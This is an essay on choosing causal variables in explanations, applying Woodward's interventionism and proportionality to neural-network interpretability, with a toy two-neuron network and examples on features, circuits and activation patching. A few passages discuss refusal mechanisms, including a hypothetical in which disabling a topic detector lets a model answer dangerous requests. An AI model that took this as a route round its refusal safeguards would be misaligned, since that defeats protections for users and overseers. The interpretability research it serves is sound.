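# Invariance, proportionality and the choice of causal variables in explanations of neural networks

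## Many true causes at several levels of one network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. For a given input, each neuron outputs one number, its activation, and a layer's activations form a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons until the outputs are good, and people usually don't decide in advance what each neuron will do. To learn why a trained network gave a particular output, researchers have to look inside it and find what the output depended on.

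A neural network's output usually has many causes. A researcher may trace the same output to one neuron, to a pattern across hundreds of neurons, or to a chain of components running through several layers, and all of these causal claims can be true together. Other sciences also find many causes at different levels. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that neuroscience describes mechanisms at increasingly large scales: synaptic transmission, neuron spiking, and learning and memory. Franklin-Hall (2016) observes in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that many of the best explanations of events in a physical world cite only high-level features, such as a criminal's anger or a rise in interest rates.

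Deciding which of the true causes belongs in a good explanation requires choosing variables. In *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2015), the philosopher of science James Woodward assumes that some choices are better than others for causal analysis and defends several criteria for telling them apart. He bases these criteria on his account of what a cause is.

### Causes and interventions

Interventionism is the view that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. It builds on the common-sense idea that we can change effects by manipulating their causes. But some ways of changing X don't show whether X causes Y, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives two examples. In the first, low atmospheric pressure moves a barometer and also brings storms. If someone sets the barometer's dial to match the pressure, the dial and the storms will stay correlated,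 although the dial doesn't affect the weather. In the second, an experimenter gives patients an ineffective drug, and they recover faster only because being treated has a placebo effect.

An intervention is a change to X that affects Y, if at all, only through X. The encyclopedia entry breaks this down into four conditions on the intervention, I:

- I alone fixes the value of X, so that X's usual causes no longer have any say in it.
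- I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. (The placebo fails here.)
- Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. (The barometer fails here, because the pressure guides the experimenter's hand and also brings the storm.)
- I leaves Y's other causes at the values they had, apart from those that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

X and Y are variables, which are quantities that can take several values but have only one at a time in a given system. A cannonball may have a mass of 10 kg or 20 kg, but not both. Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, insists that only variables can stand in causal relations. Cell membranes and ion channels are things, so a claim that one of them causes something is unclear until somebody names the variable, such as the voltage across the membrane. Likewise, "this neuron causes the output" is shorthand for a claim about the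 neuron's activation.

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, states a minimal condition for causation, labeled (M\*). X causes Y in background circumstances B if and only if some intervention that changes the value of X in B would also change the value of Y. For systems that involve chance, a change in the probabilities of Y's values is enough.

(M\*) is easy to satisfy because it requires only one pair of values and one intervention. X may make no difference anywhere else in its range. Woodward intends the condition to be this weak, and two claims that satisfy it can still differ a good deal in how much they explain.

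On his view, an explanation adds answers to what-if questions about how the explanandum (the effect or pattern to be explained) would have differed had its causes been different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, an explanation gives a general relation between cause and effect and the actual value of the cause, which together imply the actual value of the effect. The same relation must also give the values the effect would have had if the cause had been different. Birth-control pills do not explain why a man who takes them does not become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them.

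Woodward also requires an explanation to display the dependence, not just to let an answer be derived in principle from some theory. This requirement matters more for networks than for most systems. Richard Feynman helped create the theory that governs electrons, yet in the mid-1950s he remarked that he still did not understand why superconductivity occurred. Similarly, anyone who has the full list of a network's weights (its connection strengths) can compute the output for any input, so every what-if answer is implicit in the list. Yet Millière and Buckner argue in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that a complete mathematical description of a language model, as one giant function composed of many steps, would by itself be useless for explaining the model's behaviour in a specific context. Someone still has to choose variables that show the dependence.

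### Neurons and their rivals

The neuron was the obvious first choice of causal variable because programmers build it into the network, and its activation is a single number that anyone can read or overwrite. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes early studies of language models that linked individual neurons with sentiment, syntax, bias or particular strings of words. A sentiment neuron, for example, would have a high activation on a positive film review and a low one on a negative review.

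The neuron lost this position because of two difficulties. One is polysemanticity, which means that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so a high activation has no single meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the concepts a neuron responds to may combine in nonlinear ways, which makes them hard to separate. The other difficulty is that information is often spread over many neurons. Millière and Buckner report an old finding that performance tended to decline gradually when researchers disabled neurons at random. This would happen if each neuron carried only a little of the information, but it would also happen if the network had spare copies of each function.

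If information is spread across many activations, a weighted sum of them may track it better than any single one. The weights define a direction in the space of a layer's activation vectors, and the sum measures how far the current vector lies along that direction. In a well-known example, researchers have found vectors that make a language model refuse requests when added to its activations.

Some quantities need more than one dimension. A compass bearing wraps around from 360° to 0°, so a network would do better to store it as two numbers, such as how far north and how far east it points. Two directions span a plane, which is the simplest subspace larger than a line. In general, a subspace is a space of a few dimensions within the much larger space of a layer's activation vectors.

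A researcher can search for a direction or subspace that fits a concept chosen in advance, or can train a second network to learn a large set of directions. The usual tool for the latter is the sparse autoencoder, which is trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from the learned set. Each unit of this set is called a feature. One feature might be active on passages of legal prose and on almost nothing else. "Feature" has only this narrow sense here, although Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the word for any subspace. Sparse autoencoders became popular as a remedy for polysemanticity, but Saphra and Wiegreffe note that they assume the network encodes information linearly and that its features are naturally sparse. Joshi and colleagues add that a good reconstruction of the activations does not show that the learned set is the only one possible.

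The last level is the circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that is said to carry out a task. The standard example involves attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier words to the current one. Given the sequence ABABA, a model will often predict B. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how a circuit of "induction heads" can do this, with some heads searching for an earlier A and others attending to whatever came after it. A circuit, unlike an activation, is not a variable, so the claim that it causes the prediction must be about a variable attached to it, perhaps the joint activations of its parts or just whether it is intact or disabled. Papers do not always specify which variable they mean, and the two can support quite different answers about what would happen if the circuit were changed.

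### How researchers intervene on a network

Researchers can experiment on all of these units by stopping a network partway through its computation, overwriting some of its activations and letting it run on. The simplest such experiment is ablation, in which the researcher disables a neuron or a group of neurons, for instance by setting the activations to zero, and observes how the behaviour changes. Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, uses a more informative value than zero. The researcher stores the activations from one input, then runs the network on a second input and replaces some of its activations with the stored ones. If the output shifts towards the output for the first input, the replaced part matters to the difference between the two outputs.

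Patching meets the four conditions on an intervention more closely than almost any experiment on a brain or an economy. The copied number replaces the one the earlier layers would have computed. The input it came from affects the current run only through that number, and the parts of the layer that the researcher did not change keep their values.

Reading information out of a network is much weaker evidence. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the input from the network's activations, but the probe can succeed even when the network does not use that information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might recover the word from the ripples, but it would not follow that the pond represents the word.

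Intervening on a network also leaves open whether the mechanism found is the only one. Joshi and colleagues take refusal as their worked example. If replacing the activations at some layer changes how often a model refuses, that supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not the claim that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism. They make a similar point about circuits, where an ablation that changes behaviour establishes an effect of that ablation, but not yet a unique location for the behaviour. A network small enough to write out in full shows why uniqueness doesn't follow.

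### A network with two neurons

Suppose a layer contains two neurons, h1 and h2, whose activations can each be 0, 1, 2 or 3. A final unit adds them, and the output is "yes" when h1 + h2 is at least 4 and "no" otherwise. Six of the layer's sixteen possible states give "yes".

| | h2 = 0 | h2 = 1 | h2 = 2 | h2 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 = 0 | no | no | no | no |
| h1 = 1 | no | no | no | yes |
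| h1 = 2 | no | no | yes | yes |
| h1 = 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |

There are four candidates for the cause of the output. The first is h1, a single neuron. The second is the pair (h1, h2), the complete activation vector treated as one variable. The third is the sum s = h1 + h2, a direction, which is the weighted sum with both weights equal to 1. The fourth is the variable T, which is 1 if s is at least 4 and 0 otherwise.

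Suppose one input puts the layer in the state (1, 2), with output "no", and another puts it in the state (3, 3), with output "yes". Patching h1 from the second run into the first changes the first run's state to (3, 2). The sum is then 5, and the output changes to "yes".

| Variable | Number of possible values | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| (h1, h2) | 16 | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
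| s | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| T | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 2 | no | yes |

A single edit has changed all four variables and the output. By (M\*), h1, the pair, the sum s and T therefore each cause the output. For h1, the background circumstances include h2 = 2. The four variables are distinct. For example, going from (1, 3) to (3, 1) changes h1 and the pair but not s or T.

*Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (Woodward, 2022) answers an objection to counting s and T as causes. Nobody can change s without changing h1 or h2, which also cause the output, so the edit seems to violate the condition that other causes keep their old values. If the objection were right, coarse variables could never cause anything, in networks or anywhere else. Woodward rejects the requirement to hold the lower-level causes fixed. An intervention on an upper-level variable also changes its realizer, the particular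 lower-level state that gives the variable its value, to one that fits the new value. For example, setting s to 5 means putting the layer in the state (2, 3) or (3, 2), the only two states that give that value. No possible experiment could change s while holding h1 and h2 fixed, so the failure to do so is hardly a reason to deny that s is a cause.

*Downward Causation and Levels* does require that all, or almost all, realizers of a given value have the same effect, since otherwise "set s to 5" would be ambiguous. The small network meets this requirement. Both realizers of s = 5 give "yes", as do all six states in which T is 1, and all ten states in which T is 0 give "no".

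T agrees with the output in every state, but the two are distinct variables, so T can be a cause of the output. Woodward counts two variables as fully distinct when every combination of their values is logically possible. T describes the layer, and the output comes one step later. If someone cut the connections between the layer and the output, T could be 1 while the output was "no". By the same test, h1 and s are not distinct, since s cannot be 0 while h1 is 3. Neither causes the other, so it would be a mistake to draw an arrow from h1 to s to the output as if they were successive stages of a process. Both h1 and s describe the same layer, but they differ in grain, that is, in how finely they divide up its states.

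Woodward considers a stricter definition of causation, on which *every* intervention that moves X from x1 to x2, in the given background, must move Y from y1 to y2. All four variables still count as causes under this definition. With h2 held at 2, raising h1 from 1 to 3 always turns "no" into "yes". So does moving the pair from (1, 2) to (3, 2), s from 3 to 5, or T from 0 to 1.

It is true that h1 caused the "yes" and also true that T did, so truth alone does not determine which level to use. The two claims contain different amounts of information, though. The claim about h1, with h2 at 2, does not cover what would have happened if h2 had changed. The claim about T covers every state of the layer, but someone who can edit only one neuron cannot use it to work out how far to turn that neuron up.

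Choosing among such claims takes further criteria, and it is disputed whether any are adequate. Franklin-Hall objects that interventionism, even with such criteria added, favors either low-level explanations or explanations at so high a level that they are almost empty. Four criteria from Woodward's work are the main candidates. Proportionality is the degree to which a choice of cause variable captures the dependence of the effect fully and without implying any that is absent. Specificity is either fine control, where many values of the cause produce many values of the effect, or a match of one cause to one effect. A relation has invariance to the extent that it continues to hold when its cause variable is set to other values, and stability to the extent that it continues to hold when background conditions change. The relation between h1 and the output has limited stability, because when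 h2 is 0 the sum cannot exceed 3 and no change to h1 will change the output.

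## Proportionality: causes with enough detail and no more

A trainer teaches a pigeon to peck at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else. The pigeon then sees a scarlet target and pecks. Under the undemanding condition (M\*), the target's being scarlet and its being red both count as causes of the peck. Yet "it was red" seems the better explanation, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target. The example comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, and most later work on proportionality discusses it.

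In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo holds that a cause should be "required by" its effect, meaning that nothing less would have done, and "enough for" it, meaning that nothing more was needed. He defines both in terms of screening off between particular events. One event screens off another from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had the first happened without the second. A cause is enough for its effect if it screens off every more specific version of itself, and required by its effect if no less specific version screens it off.

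If the target had been red but not scarlet, the pigeon would still have pecked. Redness therefore screens off scarletness, which was not required. Being coloured was not enough, because the pigeon would not have pecked at a target of another colour. Redness was both required and enough. In the two-neuron network, the variable T (whether the sum of the activations reaches 4) is related to the exact pair of activations roughly as red is to scarlet.

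Yablo used the principle to address the worry that mental states may cause nothing, because brain states are already sufficient for their effects. Suppose a headache makes someone wince. Some exact brain state was also sufficient for the wince, but if the person would still have winced had a slightly different brain state realized the headache, then the headache screens off the exact brain state and is the better candidate for the cause.

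Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with a disproportionate causal claim. Rubenstein (2024), in *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, distinguishes three views. The first is that "scarlet caused the peck" is false. The second is that it is true but explains less than it could. The third is that it is true but misleading to say, because mentioning the exact shade suggests that the shade mattered. In his paper on minds, Yablo makes proportionality a condition on being a cause at all, though Rubenstein quotes an earlier paper in which Yablo treats it only as a normal preference between candidate causes. Woodward takes the second view, which is the relevant one for choosing among causal claims that are all true.

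### Woodward's first condition and two counterexamples

Woodward restated the idea for variables, which may have many values and need not be more and less specific versions of one another. His condition of 2010, labelled (P), describes an ideal that a causal claim can approach more or less closely. Under interventions, the values of the effect should depend systematically on the values of the cause, and the claim should meet two demands:

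- (a) It gives accurate information, explicitly or by implication, about when the effect takes each of its alternative values.
- (b) It gives only that information, so the cause variable has no alternative values that fail to go with a change in the effect.

Franklin-Hall reads (P) as requiring a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and the values of the effect. The values of RED, "red" and "not red", match "peck" and "no peck" in this way. The values of SCARLET, "scarlet" and "not scarlet", do not, because "not scarlet" includes crimson, at which the pigeon also pecks. Predictions of pecking based on SCARLET would therefore sometimes be wrong.

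Her counterexample is a variable V with just two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan. Changing V from one value to the other changes whether the pigeon pecks, so V satisfies (M\*). It also meets (a), because everything it implies about pecking is accurate, and (b), because neither of its values is idle. Under (P) as stated, V is therefore as good as RED, although it gives no information about crimson, green or any other colour.

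V is an odd variable, but a similar one can be constructed for any event that depended on something. One value is the exact low-level state that came before the event, and the other is any single exact state that would have led to a different outcome. Some very fine-grained variable will therefore always satisfy (P), so (P) cannot favour coarse causes over fine ones.

The other counterexample, which Woodward credits to Shapiro and Sober, challenges the idea that a cause should include no more than is needed for its effect. Suppose a numerical variable Y depends on another, X, so that Y = 6 when X is 3 or 22 and at no other value of X. If X is 3, that value wasn't needed, because 22 would also have given 6. But it would be absurd to deny that X = 3 caused Y = 6. The case also counts against clause (b), since changing X from 3 to 22 leaves Y unchanged. It is hard to see why a relation should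 explain less just because two of its inputs share an output.

### Woodward's replacement

Woodward accepts both counterexamples and attributes the problem to a mistaken view of what proportionality is for. A causal claim can go wrong by implying a dependence that doesn't exist or by omitting one that does. If "scarlet caused the peck" is read as a true claim, its fault is omission. His new condition, (P\*), addresses both errors. It applies when several claims about the same explanandum use different cause variables and all satisfy a minimal condition such as (M\*). Other things being equal, we should then prefer the claims that more fully show how the explanandum depends on its causes, without implying any dependence that doesn't exist.

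V now does badly because it omits the other colours. Shapiro and Sober's function does well because it gives the right value of Y for every value of X, and (P\*) does not require a one-to-one match.

The table adds a fourth variable, G, which has a different value for each shade in the spectrum, and a rule specifying which shades produce a peck.

| Variable | Values | Verdict of (P) | Verdict of (P\*) |
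|---|---|---|---|
| RED | red, not red | satisfied | as good as any of these |
| SCARLET | scarlet, not scarlet | fails (a) | worse than RED |
| V | scarlet, cyan | satisfied | worse than RED |
| G | every shade | fails (b) | as good as RED |

(P\*) is comparative. On its own, V captures everything about how pecking depends on V, and its fault shows only when RED is available as an alternative. Variables can also satisfy (P\*) to different degrees. A variable with the values scarlet, crimson, cyan and green would satisfy it better than V but less well than RED.

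These verdicts depend on what is being explained. T captures everything about how the two-neuron network's "yes" or "no" depends on the layer. If the final unit output the sum itself, T would omit most of the dependence, and the sum s would be the proportional choice. Woodward grants that the criterion is therefore partly relative to what the investigator wants to explain, and he thinks any theory of explanation must accept this.

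The tie between RED and G matters most for the choice of level. G draws many distinctions that make no difference to pecking, but the rule linking G to pecking corrects for them, so both variables convey the same dependence. (P\*) therefore permits the coarse variable, RED, but does not require it. It permits RED only because the exact shade of a red target does not affect whether the pigeon pecks.

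Some philosophers wanted proportionality to show that high-level explanations are objectively better than low-level ones, not just permissible. Rubenstein's *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* (2024) notes that Woodward gives up this aim by dropping clause (b). Blanchard, in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* (2020), isn't convinced that Shapiro and Sober's case justifies dropping the clause. This doubt has some merit, because their case shows that a many-to-one relation isn't defective in itself but offers no simpler variable to use instead, since "X is 3 or 22" is hardly an improvement on X. The pigeon example does offer one. A weaker rule could fit both cases: where two variables capture the same dependence, use the one with fewer values. Woodward calls G less economical than RED, but he doesn't count economy as part of proportionality.

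*Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, a commentary on Woodward's later book, raises a different objection. People often simplify by using variables that discard a little relevant information, as lossy compression does with a photograph, whereas (P\*) seems to count every such loss as a defect. The phrase "other things being equal" allows a tradeoff between completeness and brevity, but (P\*) doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other.

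### The objection that proportionality favours lumping

Franklin-Hall's main objection is that any version of proportionality strong enough to reject V will also recommend absurdly broad causes. Her argument runs as follows:

1. To rank RED above V, proportionality needs a further requirement, exhaustivity: the values of the cause variable should cover the whole range of circumstances that could produce the effect or its absence.
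2. Nearly every effect can come about in several unrelated ways. The pigeon would also have pecked if someone had offered it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum.
3. Interventionism accepts as a variable anything that can take at least two values. There is therefore a variable, which Blanchard names FULL, that has the value 1 if any of these things happens and 0 if none does.
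4. FULL satisfies (M\*), and its two values match "peck" and "no peck" one to one.
5. FULL covers more of the possible circumstances than RED does, so exhaustivity ranks FULL above RED for the same reason that it ranks RED above V.
6. FULL gives a worse explanation than RED. It says very little about what actually happened, and scientists do not explain things in this way.

The same reasoning applies to science. Ecologists might explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. To satisfy exhaustivity, they would have to cite a single factor that is present whenever there are more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that buries the warrens.

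(P\*) looks vulnerable because its demand for a fuller account of the dependence comes close to requiring exhaustivity. The replies differ over which premise to reject. One rejects premise 3 and admits only "natural" variables, those that correspond to real divisions in the world. Franklin-Hall doubts that this would amount to much more than copying the variables scientists already use, and Woodward has wanted to keep such metaphysics out of his account. Rubenstein adds a case where naturalness seems to give the wrong answer. Suppose a pigeon pecks at red targets and at yellow ones, and physicists then discover that all and only red or yellow objects reflect a special kind of photon that the pigeon's eye can't detect. "Red or yellow" would have become a more natural category, but the discovery shouldn't make it a better explanation of the peck.

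### Distinct variables and separate pathways

Woodward rejects premise 5 by distinguishing two variables from two values of one variable. A target cannot be both scarlet and cyan all over, so scarlet and cyan are values of a single variable. A pigeon can see a red target whether or not it is being tickled, so the target's colour and the tickling count as distinct variables under his test.

Franklin-Hall's own description of the case treats them this way. She supposes that an experimenter could change the target without changing the tickling, and that red targets and tickles cause pecking by different pathways, each of which could fail separately. If someone blindfolds the pigeon, red targets stop working but tickling still works. A model in which RED, TICKLE and STIMULATE each have an arrow to PECK can represent this by deleting only the arrow from RED. A model with a single arrow from FULL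 to PECK cannot represent the difference. FULL thus omits dependences that the separate variables capture, so it ranks below them under (P\*).

Woodward points out that scientific methods already depend on this distinction. A statistician who wanted to predict pecking would normally enter colour and tickling as separate terms in a regression. Programs that infer causal structure from data also need separate variables. When smoking causes both lung cancer and yellow fingers, these programs can use the fact that the two effects are independent once smoking is held fixed. Merging the effects into one four-valued variable would leave no independence between them to use.

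Franklin-Hall anticipated the proposal to use several variables and gave two answers. The first is that, once we compare whole sets of variables, a set containing V in place of RED will do equally well, and the preference for red over scarlet disappears. This seems wrong, because such a set still has to account for crimson, green and the rest. These cannot be separate variables, since a target that is scarlet cannot also be green, so they have to be further values of V, and adding them turns V into G. She can still fairly say that G ties with RED, which Woodward concedes. Her second answer is that the most detailed set of variables will always come out best. Woodward replies that only explanations somebody can actually produce should be compared.

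The harder problem is that objecting to every combination of distinct variables would rule out too much. T combines two distinct variables, the activations h1 and h2, but temperature also combines the motions of many molecules, each of which could have been different while the others stayed the same. Woodward does not object to temperature, so combining distinct variables cannot be a fault in itself. The objection to T must therefore depend mostly on the idea of separate pathways, and Rubenstein observes that Woodward has yet to give precise criteria for telling one pathway, or one intervention, from another.

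Whether lumping is harmless can depend partly on the explanandum. T completely accounts for how the output depends on the layer while the connections are intact, but it is incomplete if the explanandum includes what happens when somebody cuts the connection from h1. Likewise, FULL is a poor variable for finding out what a blindfold or a change of target would do. Woodward's reply therefore answers the charge that proportionality *demands* lumping, but it doesn't supply a general rule for when lumping is harmless.

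### What would have stopped this peck

Woodward's reply concerns general patterns, such as the conditions under which pigeons of this kind peck. Franklin-Hall's examples are explanations of single events, where the separate variables help less because a tickle that never took place seems irrelevant to the actual peck. Blanchard addresses single events, starting from the interventionist view that an explanation should identify interventions that would have changed the outcome.

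RED includes all the information that V does. Turning the target cyan makes it something other than red, so "making it not red would have prevented the peck" covers the cyan case and many others. RED also includes the fact that, on the actual occasion, changing only the target's colour would have prevented the peck. FULL leaves this open, because an intervention that sets FULL to 0 has to control the target, the food and the tickling together.

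For this reason Blanchard revises exhaustivity so that a variable counts as better only if it covers *alternatives* to the circumstances its rival covers, meaning circumstances that could not occur at the same time as those. Crimson is an alternative to scarlet, but a tickle is not an alternative to a red target, because both can occur at once. The revised requirement ranks RED above V and does not rank FULL against RED, so premise 5 fails.

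Blanchard adds a second principle to get the remaining verdict, that RED is better than FULL. He calls it "Specificity", but it is not Woodward's criterion of that name. If a variable combines several factors, and in the actual case there was only one whose change alone would have changed the outcome, it is better to cite that factor than the combined variable. Citing FULL suggests that preventing a tickle might have prevented the peck, but nobody was tickling the pigeon. The principle doesn't favour scarlet over red, because making the target not red would have stopped the peck whatever shade of red it was.

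In his other example, Suzy throws a rock at a window at 3.8 metres per second, and any speed above 3 would have broken it. "She threw it at more than 3 metres per second" is better than giving the exact speed, because it covers all the alternative speeds. "Either she threw it at more than 3 metres per second or a bomb went off nearby" is worse, because a bomb is not an alternative to a throw and there was no bomb to remove.

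Blanchard's account has limits, some of which he states himself. It covers only single events. If somebody asks why pigeons peck in general, he thinks a list of all the causes is a perfectly good answer. When the pigeon sees red and feels a tickle at the same moment, removing either one alone would not have stopped the peck, so the second principle needs a more complicated notion of what would have made a difference. He also considers the worry that "a red stimulus" itself lumps different causes together, since the stimulus might have been a tile or a shirt, and one can change the colour of a tile without touching a shirt. He answers that the phrase refers to the particular object the pigeon saw. Rubenstein still thinks the test may count many ordinary causes as disjunctive.

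Blanchard rightly regards his reply as a complement to Woodward's. On the combined view, an explanation of a general pattern should use separate variables for factors that vary and fail separately, while an explanation of a single event should cite the factor whose change would have made the difference. Together, the replies answer the lumping objection for cases like the pigeon, where the factors are plainly separate, but neither shows that RED is a better variable than G.

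### Half of the principle

In *Halfway Proportionality*, Vaassen (2022) argues that the two halves of Yablo's definition should be treated differently. He is writing about which causal claims are true, so his conclusion does not bear directly on which of them explain best.

Vaassen gives the example of Dougie, who wears a hat every weekday and boots only on Fridays. On Friday morning Dougie looks at the calendar, then puts on his hat and boots. The calendar's showing Friday seems to have caused him to wear the hat. By Yablo's definition it did not, because any weekday would have had the same result, so Friday wasn't required. Similarly, drinking hemlock caused Socrates' death even though another poison would also have killed him. Vaassen concludes that the "required by" half of the definition is too strict to be a condition on causes.

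The boots example tests the "enough for" half. It seems false that the calendar's showing a weekday caused Dougie to wear boots, because he doesn't wear them on most weekdays. Vaassen keeps this half and supports it by comparing how well each relation carries over to other situations. A scarlet target gets a peck in a wide variety of circumstances, but a coloured target gets one only when its colour is a shade of red.

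The "enough for" half has a difficulty that mirrors the lumping problem. Showing a Friday isn't strictly enough for the boots, since Dougie must also have boots in the house, and one can keep adding such conditions until the "cause" describes the whole situation. Vaassen blocks this by requiring causes to be reasonably natural, so the doubts about naturalness apply to his account too.

Woodward never made proportionality a condition on the truth of causal claims, so he can accept most of what Vaassen says about the hat and hemlock examples. He can agree that Friday caused the hat while holding that "weekday" explains it more fully. They disagree about the boots. (M\*) counts the weekday as a cause, since changing the day from Friday to Saturday would have changed what Dougie wore, and Vaassen wants interventionists to tighten their definition to exclude it. If Vaassen is right, citing something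 too specific still identifies a cause and only leaves the explanation incomplete, while citing something too general doesn't identify a cause at all.

### Neurons, features and routes through a network

Yablo, Woodward and their critics developed these arguments in discussing pigeons, minds and windows. Applying them to neural networks is an inference by analogy, and the cases that follow are hypothetical.

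A patching experiment with a single pair of inputs resembles a test of V. In the two-neuron network, suppose a researcher copies the whole layer from a run in state (3, 3) into a run in state (1, 2). The output changes from "no" to "yes". A variable with only those two states as its values matches the output perfectly but gives no information about the other fourteen states. The experiment supports the claim that the layer's state caused the change, but it cannot show which feature of that state mattered. Only patches from more inputs could reveal that (2, 2) also gives "yes" and (0, 3) does not, evidence that would favour T over h2 alone.

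A very narrow feature resembles SCARLET. Imagine a language model that answers in French whenever the prompt is in French, and a sparse autoencoder with one feature for French recipes and another for French news reports. If switching on the recipe feature makes the model answer in French, the feature is a cause of the French answer by (M\*). But "recipe feature inactive" includes all the news reports, which also get French answers, so the claim omits most of the pattern. A direction that tracked French in general would be more proportional. The full list of narrow French features, with a rule for combining them, would also be more proportional, but the explanation would be much longer. If the aim were to explain the model's use of cooking terms, the recipe feature might have the right level of detail.

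The analogy between features and shades is imperfect, since a target cannot be scarlet and crimson at once but two features can be active on the same passage. By Woodward's test they are distinct variables. Merging them is harmless if later layers respond to both in the same way and nobody wants to know what would happen if one stopped working. A direction for "foreign language", however, would be too broad, like "coloured" for the pigeon, since some ways of increasing it would produce French and others German.

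A neuron that responds to several unrelated things seems similar to FULL. Suppose a neuron in an image classifier has a high activation when a picture contains a cat or a car. Pictures can contain either, both or neither, so the cat and the car are distinct variables. An explanation of an output that cites only the neuron's high activation leaves open whether removing the cat would have changed the output. Blanchard's second principle favours citing the cat if the cat made the difference in this picture.

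The neuron can still be a cause despite this. To set FULL to 0, an experimenter has to control all the separate factors it lists, but a researcher can overwrite the neuron's activation in one step. If later layers respond to a high activation in the same way whatever produced it, the activation may be a well-proportioned cause of what those layers do. Lumping becomes a problem when the researcher treats the activation as a stand-in for something in the picture, such as the presence of a cat.

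Woodward's point about pathways applies most directly when a network can reach the same output by two routes. Suppose a language model refuses a request either because one group of components detects a dangerous topic or because another group detects a forbidden phrase. A single variable for "at least one detector is active" would match the refusals perfectly, but it would not predict what happens when a researcher disables the topic detector. The model would answer dangerous requests that avoid the phrase and still refuse those that contain it. Two variables, each with its own arrow to the refusal, predict both results.

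## Screening off: when lower-level detail makes no further difference

(P\*) ranks RED equally with G, the variable that has a value for every shade, because the exact shade of a red target makes no further difference to whether the pigeon pecks. Woodward calls this relation conditional irrelevance and bases his defence of upper-level explanations on it. Conditional irrelevance extends Yablo's idea of screening off from particular events to variables with any number of values.

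Let X be a coarse variable (or a small set of them), Y a finer description of the same system, and E the explanandum. Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if three things are true:

- Some intervention on X changes E.
- Some intervention on Y changes E.
- Once an intervention has fixed X, no further intervention on Y that is consistent with X's value changes E.

The clause requiring Y to matter excludes variables that never make a difference. The colour of a computer's case, for example, has no effect on a network's output, whether or not we hold X fixed. Conditional irrelevance covers cases where Y matters only through the value it gives to X. All three clauses concern what would happen under interventions, so a lack of correlation in the data isn't enough to establish them.

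Woodward concludes that when Y is conditionally irrelevant given X, an explanation in terms of X is no worse than one in terms of Y, even for somebody who could write out both. Franklin-Hall complains that high-level explanations are impoverished because they omit features on which the explanandum depends. Woodward's conclusion answers this complaint, because the explanandum may not depend on those features once X is given.

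### What screens off what in the two-neuron network

When the sum s is 4, the layer can be in state (1, 3), (2, 2) or (3, 1), and all three give "yes". Moving from (1, 3) to (2, 2) changes both neurons' activations but not the answer. At every other value of s, too, changing the activations while keeping s fixed doesn't change the answer, so s screens off the exact pair of activations from the answer.

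T agrees with the yes/no answer in every state, so it screens off s as well as the pair from that answer. If the final unit reports the numerical score instead, T no longer screens them off, because moving from (2, 2) to (3, 3) raises the score from 4 to 6 while T stays at 1.

Conditional irrelevance is a stronger condition than multiple realizability, which philosophers often cite in defence of high-level explanations. A state is multiply realizable if different lower-level states can realize it, as pain might occur in different nervous systems. Conditional irrelevance requires that switching between these realizers never affect the explanandum. For example, eight states of the layer make s even, so "even" is multiply realizable. But four of them, including (2, 2), give "yes", and the other four, including (0, 0), give "no", so the layer's exact state still makes a difference to the answer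 when s is even.

| Variable held fixed | Screens off the pair for the yes/no answer? | Screens off the pair for the score? |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | only when h1 = 0 | no |
| parity of s | no | no |
| s | yes | yes |
| T | yes | no |

Knowing all the lower-level detail doesn't settle whether any coarse variable screens it off. The philosopher Brad Weslake holds that fundamental physics answers every what-if question, and Woodward agrees that no information is missing. But this is true both when a few coarse variables capture all the detail that matters and when no such variables exist. The physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff call the second situation "model chaos", in which modeling a bulldozer would require modeling its quarks. A network's weights imply its outputs in either case, and only experiments or further analysis can show which case applies.

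### Ambiguous interventions

An experimenter intervening on the parity of s could make s even by putting the layer in (0, 0) or in (2, 2), and these give different answers. Spirtes and Scheines call an intervention like this ambiguous. Their example is total cholesterol, which Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, presents as an imaginary clinical trial. Patients on a diet that keeps total cholesterol at a medium level are 20% less likely to develop heart disease than patients on a diet that keeps it high.

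Total cholesterol has two main components, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A medium total might consist of medium amounts of both, or of high LDL and low HDL, which is more dangerous. The 20% therefore depends on which combination the diet happened to produce, and it would be a mistake to read it as the effect of total cholesterol. This would be true even in a trial with no confounding and no random error. The obvious fix is to treat LDL and HDL as separate variables.

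Dong stresses that an intervention is ambiguous only relative to an effect. Manipulating total cholesterol may be ambiguous for heart disease but not for some other health outcome. Likewise, the sum s screens off the two neurons because the final unit gives them equal weight. If that unit subtracted h1 from h2 instead, s = 3 would cover both (0, 3), which gives 3, and (3, 0), which gives −3. Intervening on s would then be ambiguous, although the layer itself was unchanged. Whether a direction is a good causal variable therefore depends on what later layers do with it, which nobody can tell from the activations alone.

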